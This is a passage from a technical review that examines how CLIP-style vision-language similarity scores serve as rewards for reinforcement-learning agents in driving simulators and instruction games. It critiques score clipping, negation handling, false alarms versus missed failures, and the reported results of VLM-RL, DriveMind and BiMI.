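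Deciding between these readings would require the distribution of scores over many safe and dangerous scenes. Huang and colleagues write only that they chose the limits empirically, to avoid extreme values and keep the scale consistent. In one of their plots, the score from the smallest CLIP model they tried stayed around −0.02 during a side collision, so the failure text scored about 0.04 higher than the success text whether or not the cars were touching. At least for that model, the failure text seems to score higher by default.

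In the same plot, the largest model's score dropped to −0.14, a clear response to the collision. Most of that drop is below the lower limit of −0.03, so clipping discards it, and a crash at −0.14 gets the same target speed of zero as a scene at −0.03. What the car learns about speed therefore depends on how the encoder ranks scenes within a band only 0.03 wide, where a small bias toward one text has a large effect.

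The limits may also explain the results when Huang and colleagues trained cars with CLIP models of four sizes. A constant score of −0.02 rescales to a third of the maximum speed, and the car trained with the smallest model drove much more slowly than the one trained with the largest. The car trained with the second-largest model averaged around 2 km/h and had the fewest collisions, which would follow if most of its scores fell below −0.03. The car trained with the remaining model was the fastest and had the most collisions, which would follow if its scores were close to 0. The researchers attribute the largest model's better balance to its greater capacity. But the paper gives only one pair of limits, and if all four models shared it, the comparison may mostly reflect where each model's scores fell relative to those limits.

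The paper applies the constants inconsistently. One algorithm in the appendix replaces the rescaling with one minus the clipped score. Our example of −0.015 would then become 1.015, and the target would be full speed or slightly more in every scene. Another algorithm computes the target speed from the raw score, which would put the target just below zero. Neither fits the reported results, in which the car averaged 19.3 km/h and earned the most reward when it stopped behind an obstacle. The formula in the main text fits both results, so the algorithms probably contain errors.

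### What the theorem proves

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem that an agent that maximizes the contrasting reward will become more similar to the success description and less similar to the failure description, and so learn the desired behavior while avoiding the undesired one. They assume that the embeddings accurately capture the meaning of the observations and the texts.

It is uncertain whether that assumption holds. If CLIP placed every dangerous scene closer to the failure text than any safe scene, hardly anyone would question the reward. The proof adds little to the assumption. Its two steps are that a state with a larger difference between the two similarities receives a higher reward, which is true by definition, and that agents tend to choose actions that lead to higher rewards.

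Even with perfect embeddings, a higher contrasting reward does not guarantee that both similarities improve, because the reward depends only on the difference between them. Suppose a scene has a similarity of 0.20 to both texts, and an action raises this to 0.26 for the success text and 0.24 for the failure text. The reward rises from 0 to 0.01, although the scene now resembles the described failure more than before.

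The theorem also covers only the contrasting reward, but the agent maximises that reward's product with the target speed. For a stationary car in the middle of its lane, this product falls as the contrasting reward rises.

In an appendix, the researchers argue that two texts make the reward more robust to disturbances than one. They prove that a small change in the picture's embedding changes the contrasting reward by at most the size of that change. But they establish the same bound for a single text in the first step of the proof, so the bound does not favor the pair. They add that if a disturbance distorts one similarity, the other can partly compensate. This can happen, but a disturbance that moves the picture from the success text towards the failure text distorts both similarities, and the two errors add up. The rescaling then divides the score by 0.03, which multiplies any error within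 the limits by 33. An error of 0.003 in the score therefore shifts the target speed by a tenth of the maximum.

The same group has since become more cautious about fixed descriptions. *DriveVLM-RL* still uses the contrasting pair as one part of its reward, but argues that fixed descriptions lack context and cannot capture where a pedestrian is heading or what they intend to do.

### How much the texts add

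In the CARLA tests, which used three training seeds and ten routes, VLM-RL completed 93% of the routes. The table compares it with other rewards from the same study and lists the texts and measurements each one used. ChatScene is a hand-written sum of terms for speed, steering, lane keeping and collisions. Revolve is a reward function that a language model wrote as code and improved with human feedback. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

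| Reward | Texts | Measurements | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD | failure | none | 0% |
| VLM-SR (Baumli and colleagues) | success, with softmax | none | 0% |
| VLM-RM (Rocamonde and colleagues) | success and baseline | none | 0% |
| LORD with a speed reward | failure | speed | 67% ± 5 |
| ChatScene, trained with SAC | none | hand-written sum | 73% ± 5 |
| Revolve | none | generated code | 83% ± 24 |
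| VLM-RL, success text only | success | speed and position | 75% ± 5 |
| VLM-RL, failure text only | failure | speed and position | 77% ± 9 |
| VLM-RL | success and failure | speed and position | 93% ± 4 |

VLM-RL's lead over Revolve is less secure than the averages suggest. Revolve's large spread would result if two of its three cars had completed all ten routes and the third only five. In that case, those two cars would have done at least as well as any VLM-RL car. VLM-RL's lead over LORD with a speed reward is wider and more consistent.

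The VLM-RL abstract reports a 10.5% reduction in collision rate and a 104.6% increase in route completion. Both figures come from training, but each uses a different baseline. Collisions occurred in 68% of VLM-RL's training episodes, compared with 76% of Revolve's. VLM-RL completed 4.4 routes per episode, compared with 2.15 for LORD plus a speed reward.

The abstract uses the smaller gain for each measure, so its choice of rivals does not inflate the result. The increase in routes would be about 130% against Revolve alone, and the reduction in collision rate would be 26% against LORD with a speed reward. The 10.5% reduction in collision rate is still weak evidence, because it amounts to eight percentage points and Revolve's collision rate had a standard deviation of 28 points. Collisions per kilometre are more informative, since VLM-RL's car drove much further in each episode. VLM-RL had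 2.5 collisions per kilometre, compared with 5.4 for LORD with a speed reward and 4.6 for ChatScene.

VLM-RL also did well outside its training town. It completed every route in Town 1 and 87% in Towns 3 and 5, ahead of ChatScene and Revolve in all three. In Town 4, which has the longest routes, it tied with ChatScene at 70%.

None of this shows how much the texts contributed. A direct test would be to train one car on the contrasting reward without the measurements and another on the measurements without the texts, but the study includes neither. Huang and colleagues instead point to the rewards that use a VLM alone. Those rewards lack the measurements, but they also use different texts and formulas, so comparing against them is only a rough substitute for that test.

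Even so, the table suggests that the measurements account for most of the improvement. No agent trained with a reward that lacked them completed a route, while adding them to a single text gave a success rate of about 76%. ChatScene did almost as well with no text. Adding the second text raised the success rate by about 17 percentage points, or about five routes out of 30. If each route were an independent trial, a gap this large between VLM-RL and its failure-only version would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

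The training figures are stronger evidence for the pair. VLM-RL completed 4.4 routes per episode, while each single-text version completed about three. It also went nearly 6,000 steps between collisions, compared with 2,500 to 3,000 for the single-text versions.

However, the single-text versions must have needed different limits. The failure text alone gives a score far below −0.03, so the original limits would always set the target speed to zero, yet that car averaged 17 to 18 km/h. The paper does not give the limits it used for these versions, and a poor choice could account for some of the difference. Other seemingly minor details also mattered. When the researchers gave the agent CARLA's built-in overhead view instead of their own version of the map, success fell to 78%, about as much as when they removed one of the texts.

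The experiment with different CLIP models also suggests that the texts contributed little. The smallest model's score barely changed during the side collision, but the car trained with it completed about as many routes and covered about as much distance in training as the car trained with the largest. If the score was just as flat in other scenes, that car's reward was based on little more than a fixed target speed and the position terms.

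The strongest sign that the texts do contribute comes from tests with different amounts of traffic. VLM-RL's car averaged 23.8 km/h on empty roads, 19.3 km/h among 20 other cars and 16.1 km/h among 40, while ChatScene and Revolve stayed between 17 and 19 km/h throughout. In the densest traffic, VLM-RL completed 80% of the routes, slightly more than ChatScene (77%) and Revolve (73%). Its average collision speed was 0.11 km/h, compared with 2.71 km/h for ChatScene and 3.53 km/h for Revolve. A faster car catches up with slower traffic more often, which explains part of the slowdown, but not why VLM-RL became slower than the other two. A target speed that falls as traffic gets denser would explain that.

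A designer could get a similar effect without text by setting the target speed from the distance to the nearest car ahead, which the simulator already tracks. Training a car on that reward, with the same position terms, would show whether the two descriptions provide any benefit beyond measuring distance.

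## Why partly matching states receive the wrong score

A similarity score that is too high can make an agent reckless if the text describes success, or overcautious if it describes failure. For example, a picture of a crash on a wide, empty road might closely match the success description "the road is clear". An agent rewarded for this similarity then gets almost as much for the crash as for driving safely. If the text is instead the failure description "two cars have collided", and the reward falls as similarity rises, too close a match lowers the reward for a state that may be safe. With this reward, the agent earns too much in an unsafe state only if the match is too weak.

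The table gives the four possible cases for a failure description with an opposite reward.

| | High failure score, low reward | Low failure score, high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe state | Correct: a near miss at a junction | Missed failure: a collision seen from an unusual angle |
| Safe state | False alarm: two parked cars with touching bumpers | Correct: a clear road |

A near miss only partly matches a description of a car crash, since nobody has hit anything, but a high score is useful there because it warns the agent before an impact. Two cars parked close together match the description in much the same way, because there is hardly any gap between them. An encoder that responds to the small gap will tend to score both scenes highly, while one that responds only to crumpled metal will score both low.

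Training makes missed failures more common and false alarms rarer, because the agent moves towards states with high reward. A false alarm about two parked cars does little harm, since the agent loses little by staying away from them. But false alarms can be so common that a real failure no longer has a distinctive score. If following a car at a safe distance and hitting it both score 0.28, while an empty road scores 0.20, the agent learns to avoid traffic. Once it is in traffic, the reward from the text is the same whether it follows the car safely or hits it.

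### Objects without relations

Many vision-language models respond mainly to the objects named in a sentence and much less to the relation between them. *NEGATE* (2026), a paper on video generation, reviews the tests behind this conclusion. In Winoground, models had to match pictures to captions that contained the same words in different orders, and they did little better than chance. On the ARO benchmark, many models treated a sentence as a "bag of words", largely ignoring word order and relations. Later work on the SugarCrepe benchmark showed that such tests contain biases a model could exploit, so a high score on one of them does not prove understanding.

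CLIP's training probably contributes to this. Recognising the objects in a picture is usually enough to pick the right caption out of a batch of 32,768, because few other captions mention the same objects, and even fewer mention them in a different relation.

Often, a dangerous scene differs from a safe one only in how the objects relate to each other. A picture of a cyclist riding beside a car contains both objects in "a car has hit a cyclist", so it can get a high failure score although nothing is wrong. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind VLM-RL, describe a related error called state entanglement. The similarity depends on the shared words rather than the change in the world that the words describe. Their example is "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which differ by one word but lead to very different states.

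They call another error "composition insensitivity", meaning that the reward does not properly depend on whether the agent completes every step or follows the right order. For example, an agent told to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" may earn a reward for only picking up the tool, and one told to "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" may earn a reward for doing both in the wrong order.

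Incomplete matches are less of a problem for failure descriptions. If the text is "the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian", a car that has run the light but not yet hit anyone should already have a high score. The order of events is still a problem. "The car enters the junction before the light turns green" describes the same events as a legal crossing in a different order, so a score that does not depend on order penalises both crossings or neither.

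### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples that include photographs, videos and medical scans. In one task, a model chooses among four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny, such as "This image includes A but not B". Most CLIP-type models did no better or only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%.

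On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption affirmed something in the picture, but only 3% of the time, well below chance, when the correct caption stated that something was absent. The wrong options included captions that deny an object in plain view, such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog. If the encoder ignores "not", that caption will score as an excellent match. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias.

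They also compared the embeddings of 24 affirmative and 24 negated phrasings for each of several objects. The two groups overlapped in CLIP but were separate in a text-only Sentence Transformer. The text version of LORD used a model of that type, so it could probably tell "No foreseeable collision in 5s." from a collision more easily than CLIP could have.

One likely cause is a shortage of training examples with negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a count in which at most 0.7% of pretraining captions contain it. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the way these models define and compare relationships between images and text also contributes. A single similarity score could handle negation poorly because a picture of a beach, for example, correctly matches "no dog", "no car", "no piano" and countless other denials, and its embedding would have to lie close to all of them.

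Failure descriptions can often avoid negation because the minus sign in the reward replaces the word "not". For example, "a collision is happening" contains no negation, and the minus sign makes it something to avoid. Descriptions of safety need negation more often. VLM-RL's success text relies partly on the word "no". *DriveMind* starts from the fixed pair "no collisions occur" and "the car is about to crash", which both describe crashes if the encoder ignores "no".

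Some failures, though, consist of something being absent, as in Alhamoud and colleagues' example of a construction site with no barriers. To describe such a failure without negation, the designer has to name something visible, such as an open trench beside a footpath.

Newer encoders have not clearly solved the problem. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement when they scaled from 86 million to 632 million parameters, or when they used the more recent encoders SigLIP and AIMV2. *Learning to Detect Cross-Modal Negation* (2026) reports that negation has no clear boundary in typical embeddings, which keeps accuracy near chance. In *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models*, Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a correction called SpaceVLM in seven languages. It helped substantially in English, Greek, Spanish and Tagalog, but its effect varied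 across languages, so a fix that works for English rules may do less for rules in another language.

Generative models, which answer questions in words, make similar mistakes. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant limitations in how 20 vision-language models handle negation. Performance first fell and then rose as model size increased. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, tested newer models on the same benchmark. Each negated question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Three models with about eight billion parameters scored between 65% and 73%. On 1,000 questions that imply a negation without using "not", "no" or "without", they scored between 50% and 64%, and GPT-4o scored 57%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was the only large commercial model tested, so these results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 handle negation.

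Cai and colleagues found that telling models to answer the positive version of the question and then choose the other option was unreliable. It lowered one small model's accuracy from 51% to 30%. Every model they tested improved when it used a one-sentence strategy it had written for itself after seeing similar questions. One model's accuracy on the explicit negations rose from 65% to 79%. A designer who uses a generative model to judge scenes could try having it write its own strategy, but this method does not apply to CLIP, which only compares embeddings.

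### Speed, graphics and small differences

A car five metres behind another may be waiting in a queue or closing at 15 m/s, a third of a second from impact. A single picture can look the same in both cases. More frames help only if the encoder keeps their order. Alhamoud and colleagues scored videos by averaging the embeddings of four frames, a common shortcut. The average does not depend on the frames' order, so a clip of a car approaching a wall gets the same score as the same frames in reverse.

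Simulated graphics also cause errors, as Rocamonde and colleagues found with their hill-climbing car, and fine-tuning does not always remove them. Huang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clips from several games. About 98% of the matches the model reported were correct in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, compared with 70% to 73% in Minigrid, where plain shapes stand for objects. These percentages are approximate, because the F1 scores in the same table are inconsistent with the precision and recall given there.

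Moving from simulation to real roads can also change the scores. DriveMind applied its contrasting reward to 10,000 overhead views derived from real dash-cam footage. A negative score means that a scene is closer to the hazard text than to the ideal text. The share of negative scores rose from 12% in simulation to 22.6% on the real footage. DriveMind describes the overall distributions as closely aligned, but the comparison uses no labels showing which frames were dangerous, so the extra negative scores could be real hazards or false alarms.

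These errors matter more because the useful differences between scores are small. VLM-RL converts a score range only 0.03 wide into speeds from standstill to full speed. Collisions are also rare. Suppose that safe frames have an average failure score of 0.26, that collision frames average 0.30, that both have a standard deviation of 0.02, and that one frame in 1,000 shows a collision. If the scores are normally distributed, 100,000 frames produce the following alarms.

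| Threshold | Collisions caught, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 | about 2,300 |
| 0.28 | 84 | about 15,900 |

Even the stricter threshold gives about 45 false alarms for every correct one. A score can therefore separate collisions from safe driving fairly well on average even when most of the frames it penalises are safe.

### Reversed, negated and shortened clips

Huang, Liu and colleagues tested several of these errors in agents that follow written instructions. Besides Crafter, they used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game with very rare rewards, and a Minigrid task in which the agent visits objects in several rooms in a set order. The agent works through a list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder", and earns an extra reward when its behavior matches the current instruction. They tried two reward models: Pixl2R, which compares the instruction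 with the latest frame, and ELLM-, which compares it with a stretch of recent behavior.

The researchers took clips with matching instructions and altered either the clip or the instruction. They played some clips backwards and put "do not" or "avoid" in front of some instructions. They also joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order of the clips or the instructions, or removed one clip or one instruction. The fine-tuned models gave these altered pairs high scores in all three environments, even though their training data had included similar pairs as counterexamples.

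If a clip shows two completed steps but the altered instruction describes only the first, a high score is reasonable because the agent has done what the text asks. The reversed clips, negated instructions and swapped steps are stronger evidence of scoring errors.

Agents trained with these rewards did worse than agents trained without them. The study's main measure combines success rates across all subtasks, so an agent can't do well by repeating one of them. In Minigrid, an agent trained with PPO alone scored 24.9, but the score fell to 12.4 with Pixl2R and 19.4 with ELLM-. In Crafter, it fell from 16.8 to 9.4 with Pixl2R and 10.8 with ELLM-. A map of rewards in Montezuma's Revenge showed that agents earned some of them where they had fallen off cliffs.

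### Unearned and missing rewards

To find out which errors harmed performance, Huang, Liu and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with simulated reward models that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents in the table also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The middle column measures how much reward the agent earned during training, so an agent that learns earlier has a higher figure.

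| Added reward model | Reward over training | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 ± 0.066 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 ± 0.073 | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 0.183 ± 0.187 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for steps in any order | 0.051 ± 0.116 | 16.7% |

When the order of the instructions did not matter, the agent kept following the last one, which was to walk to the exit door, without the key needed to open the door. Completing every step would have earned it more total reward, but it rarely discovered this.

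The researchers treat the agent with no added model as an extreme case of false negatives, since it earns nothing for following any instruction. On that reading, missing every reward does less harm than receiving some unearned ones. But the comparison is uneven, because the agent without the model still has its exploration bonus and nothing draws it away from the goal.

A more direct test either removed rewards from a percentage of targets or added a one-off reward of 0.1 to the same percentage of map locations. Unearned rewards again did more damage. But a map has far more locations than targets, so the same percentage probably creates many more unearned rewards than missing ones. The paper also doesn't report the number of training runs for these results.

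The theoretical argument treats the text-based score as a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at the total reward still to come from state $s$. A heuristic is pessimistic if

$$\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big) \ge h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The guess for a state then never exceeds what the best action would bring, judging by the guesses for the states that follow.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the goal, worth 1, is 50 steps away. The true value is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. If the scoring model wrongly judges that the agent has completed an instruction, the heuristic might place the goal 10 steps away and give a value of about 0.90. Even if its estimates for the next states are correct, the best action yields only 0.61, which is less than 0.90, so this one mistake violates the condition.

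The argument then uses a bound from earlier work on learning with heuristics. A weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent relies on the heuristic, with lower values meaning more reliance. The error that the heuristic introduces is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\sum_{t \ge 1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t) - \tilde V^*(s_t)\big] \right)$$

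Here $V^*$ is the true value under the best policy $\pi^*$, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best value in the modified problem that includes the heuristic. The sum with $V^*$ covers states that $\pi^*$ visits, and it grows when the heuristic is too low. The sum with $\tilde V^*$ covers states that the agent's own policy $\pi$ visits, and a pessimistic heuristic keeps it at or below zero. When the heuristic is too high in some states, the agent may visit them more often, which increases the second sum further.

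This feedback loop could plausibly make unearned rewards do more damage than missing ones, but the argument does not prove that they always do. Missing rewards also loosen the bound, and the lack of a simple bound for overestimates does not mean that the resulting policy is worse. The argument also assumes that the state alone shows whether the agent has fulfilled an instruction. This assumption does not suit instructions about order, which caused the largest drop in the simulated test.

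### A one-off reward above a threshold

Huang, Liu and colleagues designed a reward, BiMI, to reduce unearned rewards. For an instruction $l$ and the agent's recent behavior $\tau$, it is

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{score}(\tau, l) \ge q\} - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the score reaches the threshold $q$ and 0 otherwise. The agent collects the reward once, then moves on to the next instruction. The term $p(l)$ is the fraction of steps in the previous training round on which the instruction seemed fulfilled. If a model detects "climb the ladder" on 40% of steps, probably because it is wrong much of the time, the reward drops from 1 to 0.6.

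The researchers set the threshold using the scores of pairs known to match, and they want at least 90% of those pairs to pass. But their pseudocode uses the 90th percentile of those scores, which only about the top 10% would pass. The reported recall of 95% to 98% is consistent with using the 10th percentile, so the 90th percentile in the pseudocode is probably a mistake.

The table shows the scores with and without BiMI. DEIR is an exploration bonus for unfamiliar observations.

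| Added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The paper reports average improvements of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-, but most of the gain comes from Minigrid. There, BiMI turned a harmful reward into a useful one. Adding DEIR brought the scores to 57.7 and 56.2, hardly better than the 55.5 that DEIR achieved without any text. Montezuma's Revenge is the best case for BiMI because combining it with DEIR clearly beat DEIR alone there.

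In Crafter, every agent with a text-based reward did worse than plain PPO, and BiMI lowered the scores further. The researchers attribute this decline to $p(l)$, which reduces the reward for frequent events such as drinking water, which the agent must do repeatedly to survive.

### Reversing the sign

The findings about similarity scores also apply to failure descriptions, because the encoder computes the same score whether the designer adds it to the reward or subtracts it. A clip of a car backing away from an obstacle may score about the same as a clip of the car driving into one, and the agent would then lose reward for getting out of danger.

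The findings about learning are less certain to carry over. An unearned reward in the instruction games corresponds to a missed failure, since in both cases the agent receives too much reward in a bad state. If the ranking holds, missed failures should do more damage than false alarms. But nobody has repeated the simulated tests with a failure description, and there are two reasons to expect a different result.

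A false alarm can teach the agent to avoid a safe state by making it less attractive than the states around it, whereas a missing reward in the instruction games does not have this effect. For example, if moving traffic sets off false alarms and a parked car does not, the agent may learn to stay parked.

Second, the games give very few rewards, so a single unearned reward stands out and can keep the agent in one place. An opposite reward is close to its maximum almost everywhere, so a missed failure earns only slightly more reward than an ordinary safe state. If the failure is a collision, it also usually ends the episode.

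BiMI would need changes to work with descriptions of failures. A direct copy would give a one-off penalty when the failure score is high enough to be confident of a match. This would reduce false alarms but miss more failures, and lowering the threshold to catch them would cause more false alarms. Because the penalty is given only once, a second collision would go unpenalized. And since $p(l)$ shrinks the signal for frequent events, an agent that crashed often early in training would get a smaller penalty for each crash.

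### What a failure description repairs

The reward of Rocamonde and colleagues measures how far a picture has moved from a baseline text towards a goal text. According to DriveMind, without a negative goal this measure may reward "ambiguous or unsafe states that partially match the target description".

The concern is reasonable, but DriveMind's experiments don't test it. The car trained on that reward barely moved, so it had little chance to earn reward for dangerous driving. DriveMind also tested its own system without the contrasting reward, but this removed both the success and failure texts.

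The table uses invented similarities for three scenes to show what a failure description could add. The success text is "the road is clear" and the failure text is "two cars have collided". The last column is half the difference between each scene's similarities to the two texts.

| Scene | Success text | Failure text | Reward from success text alone | Reward from both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
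| Clear road | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Two cars collide on an otherwise clear road | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Car heads for a pedestrian on an otherwise clear road | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

With the success text alone, the agent earns the same in all three scenes. Adding the failure text lowers the reward for the collision, which is its purpose in DriveMind. The agent still earns as much in the pedestrian scene as on a clear road, because neither text mentions a pedestrian. If the camera angle made the collision match the failure text poorly, the similarity might also drop to 0.22, and the agent would again earn as much as on a clear road.

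A broader failure text, such as "the car is about to hit something", includes hitting a pedestrian, but it gives the encoder less to match because "something" has no particular appearance. DriveMind instead writes new texts when a scene looks unfamiliar, though it acknowledges that its detector may miss hazards that develop slowly.

### Changing the score

A threshold is the simplest way to keep small, meaningless differences out of the reward. In the instruction games, using the threshold and one-time reward without the $p(l)$ term raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2 in Minigrid and from 9.4 to 10.7 in Crafter, but changed it little in Montezuma's Revenge, from 0.142 to 0.137. For failure descriptions, a threshold has another drawback. It removes the gradual rise in the score as a car approaches an obstacle, so the agent gets no warning until the score crosses the threshold. Tetteh and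 Fleming consider that early signal essential.

Using several texts for the same event could reduce missed failures, because a crash that looks unlike one description may match another. A designer could describe a collision as "two cars touching", "a car on its roof" and "wreckage on the road", then use the highest of the three scores. However, each extra text could also cause false alarms. LORD and VLM-RL each used a single failure text for any given kind of input, so their results do not show whether catching more failures would outweigh the added false alarms. More phrasings are unlikely to help with negation, given that CLIP did not separate 24 negated phrasings from their affirmative versions.

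Several frames can show speed and direction, but the evidence for using them is mixed. The video version of LORD did best in the densest traffic, whereas Huang, Liu and colleagues found that a video model did worse in their games. In Crafter, only 21% of the matches reported by X-CLIP, a model trained on video, were correct, compared with 98% for CLIP with a recurrent network to combine its frames. They suspect that X-CLIP struggled because of the cartoon-like graphics.

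Another approach is to teach the encoder about time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*, point out that many methods match an instruction to the last frames of a video, although the action may have finished earlier. Their training method makes frames further apart in time differ more in their similarity to the text. Robots trained on these embeddings with only a few demonstrations did up to 49% better at manipulation tasks than those trained with earlier methods.

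That result concerns imitation of successful actions and may not extend to failures. The method also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring frames. A collision is an abrupt change, so smoothing could weaken the score when it should rise most.

Fine-tuning can correct specific errors if the training data include the cases the model gets wrong. Alhamoud and colleagues generated millions of captions with negation and fine-tuned CLIP on them. Accuracy on the four-way questions for one set of photographs rose from 39% to 47%, and to 54% when they added multiple-choice training, which still left nearly half the answers wrong. Fine-tuning on the same pictures with their original captions lowered accuracy to 35%, so the gain came from the negated captions. Adding the multiple-choice training also removed the improvement in ordinary image search that the negated captions alone had produced.

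High accuracy on stored examples doesn't guarantee a useful reward. Nearly all the matches the Crafter models found in their test clips were correct, but agents trained with rewards from those models did worse than agents trained without those rewards. Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to states unlike those in the expert clips used for fine-tuning. A learning agent reaches many such states, especially if they bring unearned reward.

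FuRL (Fu et al., 2024) addresses this by fine-tuning the vision-language model while the agent trains. It also runs a separate exploration policy so that the agent depends less on a misleading reward. Huang, Liu and colleagues consider fine-tuning during training useful but think it takes too much compute for large models. It could help with failure descriptions because new training examples could come from the unsafe states the agent has learned to exploit, but something other than the failure score would have to identify those states as unsafe.

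## Failure descriptions written for the scene during training

VLM-RL's failure text describes two cars colliding and doesn't mention cyclists or pedestrians. *DriveVLM-RL*, from the same group, measured the effect of this gap on CARLA streets with 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 bicycles and 20 motorcycles. One experiment removed the collision penalty. Hitting a vehicle still ended the episode, but hitting a pedestrian or rider had no direct consequence, so the agent could learn to avoid people only from the rest of its reward.

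By the end of training, VLM-RL's car hit vehicles in 17% of episodes, compared with 81% for ChatScene, whose reward uses no text. But over all of training, it hit pedestrians and riders 608 times on average across three seeds, and ChatScene's car hit them 556 times. VLM-RL's car was faster, which probably explains some of the difference. Still, there is no sign that a text about colliding cars taught it to avoid people.

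A generative model can write a text that names the pedestrian, but doing so takes far longer than a CLIP comparison. Both systems in this section therefore need a rule for when to generate a new text.

### New texts for unfamiliar scenes

*DriveMind* asks for one when the scene looks unfamiliar. At each step, CLIP turns an overhead picture, coloured by type of object, into an embedding $v_t$. The system starts with a fixed pair of texts about crashes and scores the picture against them with an equally weighted contrasting reward. It also keeps a store $B$ of earlier embeddings and measures the distance to the nearest one:

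$$\Delta_t = \min_{v' \in B} \|v_t - v'\|$$

If this distance exceeds a threshold, the system calls SmolVLM, a small generative model with 256 million parameters. The researchers set the threshold at a high quantile of the distances from a warm-up phase. In their timing test, the system called SmolVLM about once every 100 steps.

SmolVLM writes an explanation, a "present" text about the current risk and an "ideal" text about what should happen. For an oncoming car that drifts across the road, the paper's examples are "Oncoming car drifts over centerline, crash risk" and "Brake and steer to safe shoulder". During the run, the larger GPT-4o-mini writes its own answer for the same picture, and SmolVLM takes one training step towards it.

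With $u^I_t$ and $u^P_t$ as the embeddings of the current ideal and present texts, the reward is

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} + \rho_1 \,(\text{speed} \times \text{centre} \times \text{angle} \times \text{stability}) + \rho_2\left(\tfrac12 \cos(v_t, u^I_t) - \tfrac12 \cos(v_t, u^P_t)\right) + \lambda \cos(\hat v_{t+1}, u^I_t)$$

The product is the safety module, which uses the same kinds of measurement as VLM-RL. The last term comes from the prediction module, a small network that predicts the next embedding, $\hat v_{t+1}$, from the current one and the agent's action. This term rewards actions that should bring the scene closer to the ideal text. The weights $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\lambda$ are 1, 1 and 0.05.

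In VLM-RL the texts set a target speed, so a car could earn full reward by standing still in front of a hazard. Here the text score is a separate term that lowers the reward for a dangerous scene at any speed, which gives the agent a reason to prefer safe scenes.

The separate term also weakens the safety module. If any of the four measurements is zero, only the product is removed, so a car far outside its lane can still receive reward from the other three terms, although the researchers say that no positive reward remains in this case.

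The ideal texts are odd inputs for CLIP. "Brake and steer to safe shoulder" is an instruction, and no overhead still image matches it. Some example scenes also include brake lights or a car that fails to signal, which an image coloured by object type would not show.

### Results with cars only

The tests took place in Town 2, with three seeds per method.

| Version | Average speed (km/h) | Success rate | Collision speed (km/h) |
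|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19.4 | 97% ± 6 | 0.01 |
| Without the prediction module | 19.2 | 87% ± 6 | 0.02 |
| Without the contrasting text term | 17.6 | 67% ± 13 | 1.66 |
| Without the safety module | 0.58 | 0% | 0.14 |
| VLM-RL (fixed texts) | 19.3 | 93% ± 4 | 0.02 |

The third row is close to a test that the VLM-RL study lacked, training a car on the measurements without the texts. Success fell by 30 percentage points, which is better evidence that texts can help than anything in that study. The last ablation is consistent with the earlier results, since the car hardly moved without the measurements.

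None of the ablations compares generated texts with fixed ones. The nearest comparison is with VLM-RL, which scored only four points lower. If each seed drove ten routes, as in the VLM-RL study, the gap is about one route out of 30. The traffic settings list only other vehicles, so the tests also provide little evidence about pedestrians, the case where a generated text should help most. The researchers also planned tests in four other towns but report driving results only for Town 2.

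The comparison with VLM-RL may not come from new runs. The success rates for VLM-RL, Revolve, ChatScene and both versions of LORD match those in the VLM-RL paper, including the standard deviations. Retraining would almost certainly have changed some of them, so the researchers probably reused the published figures, although they describe evaluating every method on the same hardware. If so, LORD's failure here is the same result the VLM-RL paper reported and adds no new evidence against LORD.

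A training run of one million steps took about 56 hours on two graphics cards, or 0.2 seconds per step. SmolVLM runs in the background and takes three seconds to write new texts, so at that pace the reward keeps using the old ones for about 15 steps. If a pedestrian steps out, the new text may arrive after the car has passed.

### A detector in front of the language model

DriveVLM-RL keeps VLM-RL's two fixed texts and adds a second path for people and animals. The first path computes the static score $R_{\text{static}}$ by applying VLM-RL's contrasting reward to an overhead picture at every step.

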